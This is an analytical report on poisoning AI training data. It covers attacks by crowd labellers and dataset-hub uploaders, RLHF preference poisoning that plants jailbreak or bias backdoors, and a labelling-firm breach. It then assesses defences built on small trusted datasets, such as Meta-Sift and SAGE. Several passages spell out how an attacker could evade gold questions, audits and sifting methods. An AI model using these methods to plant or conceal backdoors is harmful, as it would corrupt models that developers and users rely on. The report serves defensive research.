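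Someone who only labels photographs can't add a trigger to them, so the attacker needs one that is already there, such as a company's logo. She also can't choose which photographs she labels, because they are assigned at random. If the logo appears in 1,000 of the 100,000 photographs, she can expect about seven of those to be among her 725. That is fewer than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo in earlier experiments.

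Many platforms let workers choose their own tasks, which would remove the protection of random assignment. An attacker who does 5% of the work supplies 15,000 of the 300,000 labels. If she labelled each item from two of her accounts, she could control 7,500 items, ten times as many as under random assignment. She would need only 2,000 labels to control every photograph with the logo.

Written answers are even more exposed, because buyers usually pay only one person to write each one. Someone who controlled 5% of the accounts would write 5,000 of 100,000 answers and could put a trigger in any number of them.

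Gold questions don't catch her either, because they identify people who get ordinary items wrong. She can answer all of those correctly and lie only about the logo. Her accounts will have excellent scores, and the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each worker's reliability from agreement with others, will give her votes extra weight.

A group that only wants money can defeat gold questions by sharing notes. If the developer has 200 gold questions and shows 20 to each worker, a group with 100 accounts will see each gold question about ten times, but an ordinary item at most three times. The group can then tell which questions are gold, answer those carefully and guess the rest. Replacing the gold questions regularly makes this harder. If an expert needs six minutes to write and check each question, at $50 an hour, a new set of 200 costs $1,000.

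### What checks on workers add

A determined attacker can buy accounts fairly cheaply. On a project with 10,000 contractors, 5% is 500 accounts, which would cost $35,000 at the $70 each that the seller on WhatsApp asked. The attacker would probably lose some of that money to scams and bans, and she would have to get all the accounts onto the same project. However, the data's buyer would pay her for every task.

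Identity checks raise an attacker's costs. Suppose the platform spends $2 on checking each worker's documents and $5 on a 15-minute video call. For 10,000 contractors, that comes to $70,000, which adds 1.4% to a wage bill of $5 million if each works ten hours at $50 an hour. But someone could pass a single check at registration and then rent out the account. To guard against this, the platform would have to repeat the calls at unpredictable times, at $50,000 a round.

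Such checks can also affect honest workers' privacy. The privacy group Noyb has filed complaints against Scale AI over the way Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). Some firms take screenshots of workers' computers at random moments. These can catch someone with ChatGPT open, but they can also capture private messages, and the firm then has to keep the screenshots safe.

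A good work history does not guarantee that a crowd worker is reliable. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval rate above 98%, yet the researchers flagged more than four in five of the participants on Mechanical Turk. Of the Mechanical Turk participants, 40.8% had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which may mean that a few people held many of the accounts. Residential proxies would hide such a pattern.

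The buyer could instead look for pairs of accounts that keep agreeing on wrong answers, but random assignment makes such pairs hard to find. If 2,000 accounts each label 150 of the 100,000 photographs, any two accounts will have only 0.15 photographs in common on average.

The buyer could also send a random sample to workers from a different vendor. At the prices used earlier for photographs, three new labels for each of 5,000 items would cost about $2,700. The sample would contain about 36 of the 725 items that the attacker controls. It would also contain about 270 items where the old and new majorities disagree because of honest mistakes, so the buyer would still have to check whether the same accounts repeatedly gave the labels that the new majority rejected. This is worth trying, but it works much better against a group that often gives false labels than against one that does so only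 when an item contains a particular logo.

### Poisoned preferences

Some labelling tasks have no clear right answer, which makes dishonest labels harder to spot. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Workers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) gives the usual formula for the choices. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

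e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 90% of honest workers prefer a polite response to a rude one. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the polite response 2.2 points higher. If an attacker reverses 5% of the labels at random, the share of labels favouring the polite response falls to 86% and the gap to 1.8 points, so the chatbot still learns to be polite. But if she reverses only the labels on prompts that contain her trigger, she may control every label on those prompts, and the reward model will then learn to score the rude response higher whenever the trigger appears.

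*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) shows that poisoned preference data can make chatbots comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In tests on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, creating the backdoor required poisoning at least 5% of the preference data, and the backdoor was stronger at 10%. Poisoning only the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning stage didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new topics.

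A similar share was enough to cause a less dangerous behaviour. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack that reverses carefully chosen labels without rewriting any responses. The researchers reversed 5% of the labels in a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons, or about 16,500. The resulting chatbot gave unusually long answers when a prompt began with the trigger word, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). At three minutes per comparison, a worker would need 825 hours to supply that many, and at $15 an hour the buyer would pay her about $12,400.

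Other attacks have needed less of the data, 1% to 5% according to a summary of earlier work in *GREAT* (2025). *Best-of-Venom* (2024) made chatbots mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably, and succeeded more than 95% of the time in many experiments. Its attackers could add examples to both the preference data and the fine-tuning data. Getting the two datasets from separate suppliers might help, because an attacker would then have to compromise both suppliers.

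The 2023 jailbreak study also found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite in 2025. The training method may explain the difference. In the jailbreak study, the poisoned share also determined how often reinforcement learning included the trigger and gave a harmful response a high score. Souly and colleagues tested pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, which have no such step. They also tested simpler behaviours, so their result doesn't show that a few hundred bad preference labels would be enough.

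If the attack depends on the share of poisoned labels, a larger preference dataset is harder to poison because the attacker has to supply more labels. But on a project that collects one label per comparison, an attacker with 5% of the accounts already has the share that the 2023 experiments required. The attacker would still need enough prompts with a suitable trigger, which is easy if workers write their own prompts and harder if they only choose between responses.

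More recent attacks don't need a fixed trigger word. *GREAT* uses emotional language as the trigger, so the backdoor also responds to wording that never appeared in the poisoned examples. A developer who found one poisoned example couldn't find the others by searching for a shared word.

### Breaches at labelling firms

An attacker can also break into a labelling firm instead of working for it. In spring 2026 Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed a security breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) linked the breach to LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services. Hackers had planted code in LiteLLM that stole passwords and other credentials. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and had moved promptly to contain the damage.

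Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor hasn't confirmed how much it lost. The hackers allegedly offered the data for $1 million, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. If the theft included even a few days' worth of expert answers, a buyer would get them for much less than Mercor paid.

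By late April, contractors had brought at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), they allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Firms collect such material when they verify workers' identities, so stronger checks make a later breach worse. Mercor disputed the claims and called them speculative. Meta paused its work with the firm. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

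All of this concerns theft, and no report mentions anyone changing Mercor's data. An intruder who can only read a labelling firm's files can still learn which questions are gold and what reviewers look for, which would help her poison the data later through ordinary accounts. An intruder who can also edit the files could change labels after the firm has checked them. Records signed when the firm checked the labels would reveal such changes, unless she also stole the signing key.

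### Dataset hubs and data sellers

An attacker needs multiple accounts and a lot of work to poison a labelling project, but only one account to upload a poisoned dataset to a hub, where other people may use it without asking who made it. *Best-of-Venom* calls its attack realistic because developers commonly train on public preference data, some of it uncurated.

Uploading an altered copy of a dataset is an easy way to corrupt a training set. An attacker can download a popular dataset of 100,000 examples, change 100 of them and upload the result under a similar name. A developer who compares the two versions will find the changes in minutes, but only if she knows which is the original. Model makers' records are often too vague to show later which copy they used.

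Account names can change hands, as expired web domains do. Suppose a university group publishes a dataset and later deletes its account. If the hub lets someone else register the old name, that person can upload a different dataset at the same address, and every script that still points there will download it. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a name.

The original owner of a dataset, or someone who steals her password, can also change it without telling its users. A script that downloads a dataset by name usually gets the latest version. Hackers attacked the software package LiteLLM in this way. They used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Even at one million a day, there would be about 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

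Malware and poisoned data are different problems, even when they come from the same website. LiteLLM's malicious code harmed a company as soon as a computer ran it. Some dataset files can cause harm in the same way, because they contain a program that runs when someone loads them. Security software can look for such programs, and a developer can avoid most of the risk by using plain text or table formats. Poisoned examples are ordinary sentences or pictures that do nothing until someone trains a model on them. A malware scan won't detect them because they contain no program.

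Dataset collections spread one bad source to many users. Anyone who trained on the whole Pile also trained on the pirated books in Books3. Combining many sources dilutes a bad one, but this helps only against attacks that depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. If the 450 datasets in the Flan Collection were all the same size, an attacker would have to poison 23 of them to reach 5%. If the attack needed only 100 poisoned examples, she could put them all in one dataset.

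Buying data doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Mercor is accused of training clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. The firm disputes the lawsuits' claims, but a client would have had trouble checking them. Stolen data can also be resold. If someone buys the Mercor files, rewrites them a little and sells them through a broker, the next buyer will see well-written expert answers and a contract that promises clear rights.

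### What contracts, audits and pinned versions achieve

A buyer can write a contract that requires the vendor to name its subcontractors, supply every individual label with a stable account number, and assign items at random. The account numbers are especially useful, because when she finds one false answer she can check everything else from that account. The contract can also entitle her to a refund if an audit finds too much bad work. Workers may still use chatbots despite the contract, as Mercor's experience shows.

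Audits work well against common fraud but can miss rare sabotage. Suppose the company that ordered 10,000 medical answers pays independent nurses $50 an hour to review 200 of them. At half an hour each, the review costs $5,000. If 5% of the answers are bogus and the nurses can recognise them, the sample will almost certainly include some, and the company can estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points. If a saboteur has planted only 25 bad answers, the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a nurse who sees it may find nothing wrong. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $250,000.

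Pinning means telling the download program to fetch one exact version of a dataset, usually identified by a hash, instead of the latest. It takes almost no effort and protects against silent updates and the takeover of an old account name. A company that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM wouldn't have downloaded the malicious ones during those 40 minutes. But a pinned dataset keeps any poison it already contained and doesn't receive corrections. A developer who had pinned the original LAION-5B would still have the links to abuse images that its maintainers later removed, so she has to watch for corrections and decide each time whether to move to the new version.

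## Can a small trusted set protect a large unchecked one?

Contracts, audits and pinned versions still leave most of a large dataset unread. A developer could instead verify a small part of it carefully, then use that part to find poisoned examples in the rest or to repair a model that has already trained on them. Many published defences work this way, and their designers usually assume that the developer already has a small, clean base set.

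### What a base set does

Suppose a developer has 50,000 labelled animal photographs from strangers and 1,000 that her own staff took. She can use the 1,000 in several ways.

- Detection: a program learns from the base set what ordinary photographs look like and flags any of the 50,000 that differ. Some programs judge finished models instead. They use the base set to train several hundred small models, half of them deliberately poisoned, and learn to tell the two kinds apart.
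- Backdoor removal: the simplest method is to fine-tune the finished model on the base set and hope that it forgets the trigger. Other methods search for a small pattern that makes the model answer "fox" whenever it is pasted onto a clean photograph. This pattern is probably close to the trigger. The program pastes it onto photographs from the base set, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model to ignore it.
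- Robust training: the training program gives each of the 50,000 photographs a weight and adjusts the weights so that the model does well on the base set. A fox labelled "dog" makes the model worse at recognising the staff's foxes, so its weight falls.

### One bad image in a hundred

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested what happens to five such defences when a few poisoned examples get into the base set. One is a detector that looks for unusual fine patterns in images. Of the others, MNTD judges whole models, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors, and MW-Net adjusts the weights of training examples. The researchers used three image collections: CIFAR-10, photographs of German traffic signs, and handwritten digits.

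| Defence | Size of base set | Result with a clean base set | Bad examples added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | Catches 99.95% of poisoned images | 1 | Catches 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | Ranks a poisoned model above a clean one 99.92% of the time | 10 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | Attack still works 18.83% of the time | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | Attack still works 12.58% of the time | 8 | 81.82% |
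| MW-Net | 100 | Model is 91.18% accurate | 20 | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image marked as clean made the frequency detector much worse than random guessing, which would catch half of the poisoned images. This is probably because the poisoned images all carry the same trigger, so when one of them is marked as clean, the detector classifies the trigger as normal wherever it appears.

I-BAU pastes the suspected trigger onto fewer base-set images than the other backdoor-removal method does, so a few truly poisoned images can more easily cancel the effect of the altered ones.

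Zeng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% of poison in the base set. Their figures support this only for I-BAU, at 0.8%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse at 3%. MW-Net had 20% wrong labels in its base set and still did much better than the 70% accuracy achieved with no defence. Some defences tolerate mistakes far better than others, so a developer who can't guarantee a perfectly clean base set should choose a defence carefully.

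### Where a clean base set could come from

The easiest way to get a clean base set is to make it. If an employee takes one photograph a minute and earns $20 an hour, 1,000 photographs of dogs and foxes cost $333. This doesn't work for rare diseases or for web pages from 2015. The new photographs also have to resemble the old ones closely enough to be compared with them.

The developer could also take her base set at random from the untrusted data. Whether this is safe depends on how common the poison is. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a random 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. But if 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, there is a more than 99% chance that a random 100 will include at least one poisoned example. Random selection works best on huge datasets with very little poison, but the developer doesn't know in advance how much of her data is poisoned.

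She might therefore pay people to inspect the candidates. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional labellers from three companies. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. One attack changed only labels, five changed only the content of images, and ten changed both. Three labellers inspected each dataset, and nobody saw more than one. They had to decide whether each image was clean and matched its label.

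The labellers caught about 92% of the images with altered labels, and about 89% of those where the attacker had changed both label and content. When only the content had changed, they missed over 86%. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. They also wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images.

We can use these rates to estimate how clean a base set would be after inspection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are poisoned. About 818 of the 900 clean images pass. If the attacker changed only labels, about eight poisoned images also pass, so inspection cuts the poisoned share from 10% to 1%. A base set of 100 images chosen from those that passed would still have roughly a two-in-three chance of containing at least one poisoned image. If the attacker changed only content, 86 poisoned images pass and the share falls only to 9.5%.

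More inspectors wouldn't help much. Suppose three people look at each image independently, and the developer rejects anything that even one of them flags. About 64% of the content-only poison would still get through, and she would also reject a quarter of her clean images.

Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, so even an untouched photograph looks blurred and blocky. Tampering might be easier to see in larger pictures, or the attacker might have more room to hide it. Only three people inspected the label-only attack. Still, the gap between 92% and 14% is too large to blame on a few careless labellers.

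Five existing automatic methods for picking out clean images did no better overall. One reconstructs a typical member of each class and chooses the images nearest to it. Against Narcissus, a content-only attack, every image it chose from the attacked class was poisoned. Narcissus makes images look more typical of their class to a model, which may be why the method chose them.

### How Meta-Sift works

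Zeng and colleagues designed their own method, Meta-Sift, to find a clean base set inside a poisoned dataset. It looks for a way to split the data in two so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. If B is the part used for training, Meta-Sift tries to maximise

the total loss, on all examples outside B, of a model trained on B

where the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to an example's label. B must also contain most of the data.

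Suppose a dataset has eight correctly labelled photographs of dogs and foxes, and two photographs of foxes labelled "dog". A model trained on the eight will classify the other two as foxes, which contradicts their labels and gives a high loss. If a mislabelled fox replaces a correctly labelled dog in the training set, the model becomes less sure about foxes and the held-out dog is easier to predict, so the loss should fall. The split with the highest loss is therefore likely to be the one that separates clean data from poisoned data.

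Trying every split is impossible, because for 50,000 images the number of splits has more than 15,000 digits. Meta-Sift instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights gradually:

1. Train an image model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every image counting equally.
2. Go through the data again in small batches. For each batch, take a trial training step, then adjust a tiny second network that sets each image's weight according to its loss. The adjustment lowers the weight of images that the model predicts badly after learning from the others. Then take the real training step with the new weights.
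3. Do all this five times with different random seeds, to get five pairs of networks.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, differently for each pair, and average the five weights.
5. Take the images with the highest average weight from each class.

Meta-Sift took about eight minutes on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues tested it against 12 attacks on that dataset, and against most of the same attacks on traffic signs, faces and three small parts of ImageNet. Every base set of 1,000 images it chose was entirely clean. When I-BAU used these base sets, a standard backdoor in the traffic-sign model worked 10.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% when I-BAU used a truly clean base set and 96.6% when it used a random selection from the poisoned data.

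The method depends on poisoned examples being surprising to a model that has learned from clean ones. A fox labelled "dog" is clearly surprising, but a correctly labelled fox with a faint pattern added is less so. On the traffic signs, Meta-Sift could choose about 4,000 images without error when the attacker had changed only labels, but only about 2,000 against Narcissus. Clean examples can also be surprising. A Shiba Inu correctly labelled "dog" may get a low weight because it looks like a fox, so the base set will probably contain few unusual cases.

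### How an attacker could defeat it

Meta-Sift assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones. When 40% of the attacked class was poisoned, the base sets it selected were still clean. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the images it selected from the attacked classes were poisoned, depending on the attack. If most of a class is poisoned, the poisoned images become the norm, and a model trained on them fits the clean images poorly.

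Zeng and colleagues consider this attack impractical because an attacker would need to control 200 million image-text pairs to poison half of the training data for CLIP, an OpenAI image model. But their assumption applies to each class separately. If a dataset has 30 pictures of a rare orchid, an attacker needs to add only 31 to make up most of that class.

An attacker could also disguise the poison. Zeng and colleagues added noise to poisoned images so that a clean model would no longer have a high loss on them, or so that earlier Meta-Sift networks would give them high weights. Meta-Sift still selected clean base sets. This is good evidence that it can resist a disguised version of BadNets, the patch-based backdoor, which still worked about 90% of the time after the disguise. The evidence for Narcissus is weak because the noise cut its success rate from 100% to below 10%, so the disguised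 images were hardly poisonous any more. Nobody has shown that a better disguise is impossible, and Zeng and colleagues call this an open question.

### How large must the base set be?

Zeng and colleagues say that a clean base set of less than 1% of the dataset is enough for effective defences, citing two earlier papers. In their tests of backdoor removal, the base set was 1,000 of about 39,000 traffic signs, or 2.6%. The frequency detector needed 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, or 0.2%.

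*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a backdoor that is much harder to remove. An ordinary backdoor makes a model give one particular wrong answer, but this one lets the attacker choose the wrong answer from any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs. The trigger is a grid of 30 black and white squares that encodes the chosen class. Classes that look alike to a model get similar codes, so learning the trigger for one breed of dog helps the model learn the triggers for other breeds.

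This makes the attack very efficient. With 2,000 poisoned images, or two per class, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 80.1% of the time, and with 5,000 it did so 95.5% of the time. Another test poisoned only one image in each of 100 classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900 classes. As that number grew, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. A developer therefore can't protect an important class by checking only the images in that class.

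Schneider and colleagues tried four methods of removing backdoors with 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images, and stopped any method that lowered the model's accuracy by more than two percentage points. The best result reduced the 2,000-image attack's success rate from 80.1% to 70.1%. No method reduced the success rate of the 5,000-image or 8,000-image attacks by more than one point. Fine-tuning required about 40% of the clean data, or 512,466 images, to completely remove even the weakest version of the attack.

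Checking that many images would cost about $275,000 at the 54 cents each worked out earlier for three votes, compared with about $540 for a base set of 1,000. Meta-Sift wouldn't provide that many either, because Zeng and colleagues expect it to find only about 5% of a dataset reliably across different attacks. A developer with half a million verified images could also train on those alone.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 1% claim comes from small datasets and defences designed for backdoors with a single target, and it counts a defence as successful even if the attack still works some of the time. The 40% figure is for completely removing a backdoor with a thousand targets, using one simple defence. Schneider and colleagues didn't test whether a base set could help find the poisoned images before training, which might have been easier because their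 trigger is a visible patch. But their result shows that no fixed percentage is safe for every attack.

A small percentage of a dataset can also be a lot of work to check. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which a person can look through in an afternoon. One per cent of a billion documents is 10 million, which would cost about $3.3 million to read at one minute each.

### Using a trusted model instead

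A developer without a base set might be able to use a model that someone else has trained. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an open version of CLIP, which learned from image-caption pairs and can estimate how well a label fits a picture without further training.

The developer first trains her own model on the suspect data. The method then gives every image two scores, both using the formula

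score = −log(probability that the model gives to the image's label)

CLIP's score is high when the label doesn't fit the image, which suggests that someone has changed the label. The other score comes from the developer's own model after five passes through the data. It is unusually low when the model learned the label very easily, which suggests that the image contains a trigger. The method treats images as suspicious if they are in the highest tenth of CLIP's scores or the lowest tenth of the model's. It treats images as clean if they are in neither the highest fifth of CLIP's scores nor the lowest fifth of the model's. It then trains the model further on the clean images, trains it to unlearn the labels of the suspicious ones, and moves its answers on them closer to CLIP's.

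On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, and took less than three minutes after the initial training. Eight competing defences left the average between 20% and 46%. The method flags at least a tenth of the images whatever the dataset contains. No more than about 5% were poisoned in these experiments, so at least half of the flagged images were clean. Flagging clean images does less harm here than in a method that deletes them, because CLIP still provides a sensible answer for each one.

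In the same experiments, Xu, Yang and colleagues gave four older defences a perfectly clean base set containing 5% of the data. The attacks' average success rate still ranged from 12% to 55%, depending on the defence, so a clean base set does not guarantee protection. Three of the four defences did better with the much larger set that CLIP had helped to select, even though it might have contained some poison.

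The method fails when CLIP can't recognise the images. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested it on 17 datasets with three attacks each. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP classified only 13.4% of the images correctly, when guessing among ten digits would get about 10%, and one attack still worked every time. But CLIP can be useful even when it is fairly inaccurate. When the researchers added noise to its answers on a dataset with 100 classes, the defence kept working until CLIP's accuracy fell to 11.6%, which is more than ten times the rate for guessing.

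This approach moves the problem of trust from the data to CLIP. The CLIP model in the main experiments was trained on LAION-2B, a URL-list dataset that outsiders could have altered. Xu, Yang and colleagues therefore tested a CLIP model with its own backdoor. Their defence still removed the backdoor from the developer's model and didn't transfer CLIP's backdoor to it. But they used only one kind of trigger, a simple fixed patch that is easy to detect from the developer's model alone. A subtler backdoor in CLIP could give a different result.

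### Learning from known poison

A base set normally contains only clean examples, so a defence has to treat anything unusual as suspicious. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that an expert who verifies images carefully may also find some poisoned ones, which show what this particular attack looks like. Their method uses both kinds, and on CIFAR-10 it needs only 22 verified images, 20 clean (two from each class) and two poisoned.

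Training a detector on 22 images would be hopeless, because it would simply memorise them. SAGE instead trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers so that similar images get similar lists. It then compares every unverified image with the 22. If s is the similarity between two images, measured from −1 to 1, each verified image gets a weight of e^(τs), where τ is a number learned in training. The estimated probability that the new image is poisoned is

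total weight of the verified poisoned images ÷ total weight of all the verified images

and SAGE deletes the image if this is at least one half. With 20 clean and two poisoned images, each poisoned one needs on average ten times the weight of a clean one. If τ is 13, this means that the new image must be more similar to the poisoned images by about 0.18. The paper also gives a value of 3.5 for what appears to be the same network, and in that case the difference would have to be about 0.65.

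Han and colleagues tested three attacks that try to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, without a trigger and without changing any labels. Each attack used 500 poisoned images among 50,000. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total, so between a third and a half of the images it removed were clean. After the removal, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials, down from between 15% and 100%. EPIC, a defence that uses no verified images, was about as effective against one of the attacks but deleted around 20,000 images.

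The results for backdoors are weaker, though all these attacks also left the labels correct. SAGE cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but three other backdoors still worked 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

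The choice of clean examples also mattered. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. If the trusted set contains no frog images, for example, a clean frog image may look more like the poisoned images than like any image in the set.

SAGE did better than Meta-Sift in these tests, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Han and colleagues deleted the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked as least likely to be clean, and these included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift so that its highest-ranked images would be clean, and did not claim that its lowest-ranked ones would be poisoned.

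The main practical difficulty is finding the two poisoned images. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an expert would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. At half an hour each and $50 an hour, this would cost $5,000. The labellers in Zeng's experiment missed most of this kind of poison, so they would have had to examine about 1,400 images, and they would have wrongly flagged about 130 clean ones. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, even a perfect inspector would have to read about 8 million to find two. SAGE is most useful after an incident, when investigators have already traced a model's bad behaviour to a few examples.

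Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if one of the 20 images verified as clean is poisoned, or if the attacker knows about SAGE. An attacker who did could make her poisoned images as different from one another as possible, so that two of them reveal little about the rest. This would probably make each one less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What a defence costs a clean model

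Most developers who run a defence don't know whether their model is poisoned, so they need to know how the defence affects a clean model. In published comparisons, researchers usually report how much accuracy a poisoned model loses and attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue in *TARE* that this figure combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the defence has on any model, poisoned or not.

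They separate the two by training a twin, a model with the same design, settings and random seed but without the poison, and running the same defence on it. The accuracy the twin loses is called the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. The software didn't allow an entirely clean run, so most twins contained ten poisoned images, too few to create the backdoor. Removing these images changed the tare by at most 0.35 percentage points.

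The table gives losses in percentage points, averaged over up to 11 repetitions, for five defences against BadNets on CIFAR-10. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on the base set, then trains the original to resemble the copy. SAU is another method of removing backdoors.

| Defence | Lost by the poisoned model | Lost by the clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
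| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

A sixth defence, ABL, cost the clean twins 33 points and so practically destroyed them. If p is the probability that a model is poisoned, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × loss of a clean model + p × loss of a poisoned model

For a developer who thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor, this is about 0.14 points for fine-tuning and 5.7 for I-BAU. The figure for fine-tuning is small enough to justify running it as a precaution, but I-BAU would make sense only if she had good reason to suspect poisoning.

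This loss of accuracy also depends on the size of the base set. Fine-pruning removes parts of a network that clean images don't activate, then fine-tunes the rest. It lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 with all of it. A small base set may therefore be cheap to verify but lead to a larger loss of accuracy.

Xu, Xu and Zhu also found a mistake in BackdoorBench, the benchmark they used, that had made some defences look better than they were. For three of its 16 attacks, the settings schedule the first cut in the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, but training stops at 100, so the cut never happens. These models therefore start out less accurate than they should be, and any defence that includes more training seems to improve them. When the researchers corrected the setting for one of the three attacks, three defences based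 on fine-tuning went from raising the clean twin's accuracy by 1.84 points on average to lowering it by 0.78.

This affects the CLIP-guided defence, whose tests included all three attacks. Its reported accuracy gain after one of them, WaNet, was 3.4 points. In the new experiments, a clean twin also gained 2.43 points, about two thirds of the poisoned model's gain. With the corrected setting, the defence lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.41 points. This is still a small loss, and it doesn't cast doubt on how well the method removes backdoors.

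A clean twin would also have been useful in the SAGE experiments. Against one attack, a competing defence deleted only about 205 of 50,000 images, yet the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Losing so few images is unlikely to have caused that large a drop, and most of it probably came from differences in training.

*TARE* covers only small image models, and several of its predictions recorded in advance were wrong. It also can't establish exactly how much of a poisoned model's loss comes from removing the backdoor, because poisoned models often start out less accurate than their twins.

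### Does any of this work for language models?

Almost all the evidence in these five studies comes from image classifiers. Four of the studies used only images. The fifth, by Xu, Xu and Zhu, includes some exploratory tests on language models, but they say that none of their claims rests on those tests.

Some of the methods would be hard to transfer to web text. Meta-Sift takes the same number of examples from each class, or keeps the classes in proportion, but ordinary web text has no classes. It also depends on poisoned examples being surprising, and much harmless text is surprising too, such as poetry, tables of chemical data or a page in Welsh. The five pairs of networks need ten passes through the data between them. This takes minutes for 50,000 small images, but for a pretraining dataset it would take more computation than the training itself unless the networks were much smaller than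 the final model. A text version of the CLIP-guided method would need a language model known to be clean, and developers train most language models on the same kind of unchecked web text.

Fine-tuning datasets are a more promising starting point, because they are much smaller and people can sort the examples into tasks. SAGE's approach might work there if a developer already had a few poisoned examples and a good way to measure how similar two texts are. Han and colleagues say that data other than images would need separate tests.

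The simplest defence, further training on clean data, has had mixed results in language models. It nearly removed the German backdoor that Souly's team planted when the clean examples targeted that backdoor, but the strongest agent backdoors from Hu's team survived three stages of clean training. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on a small trusted dataset may weaken a backdoor but can't assume it is gone.
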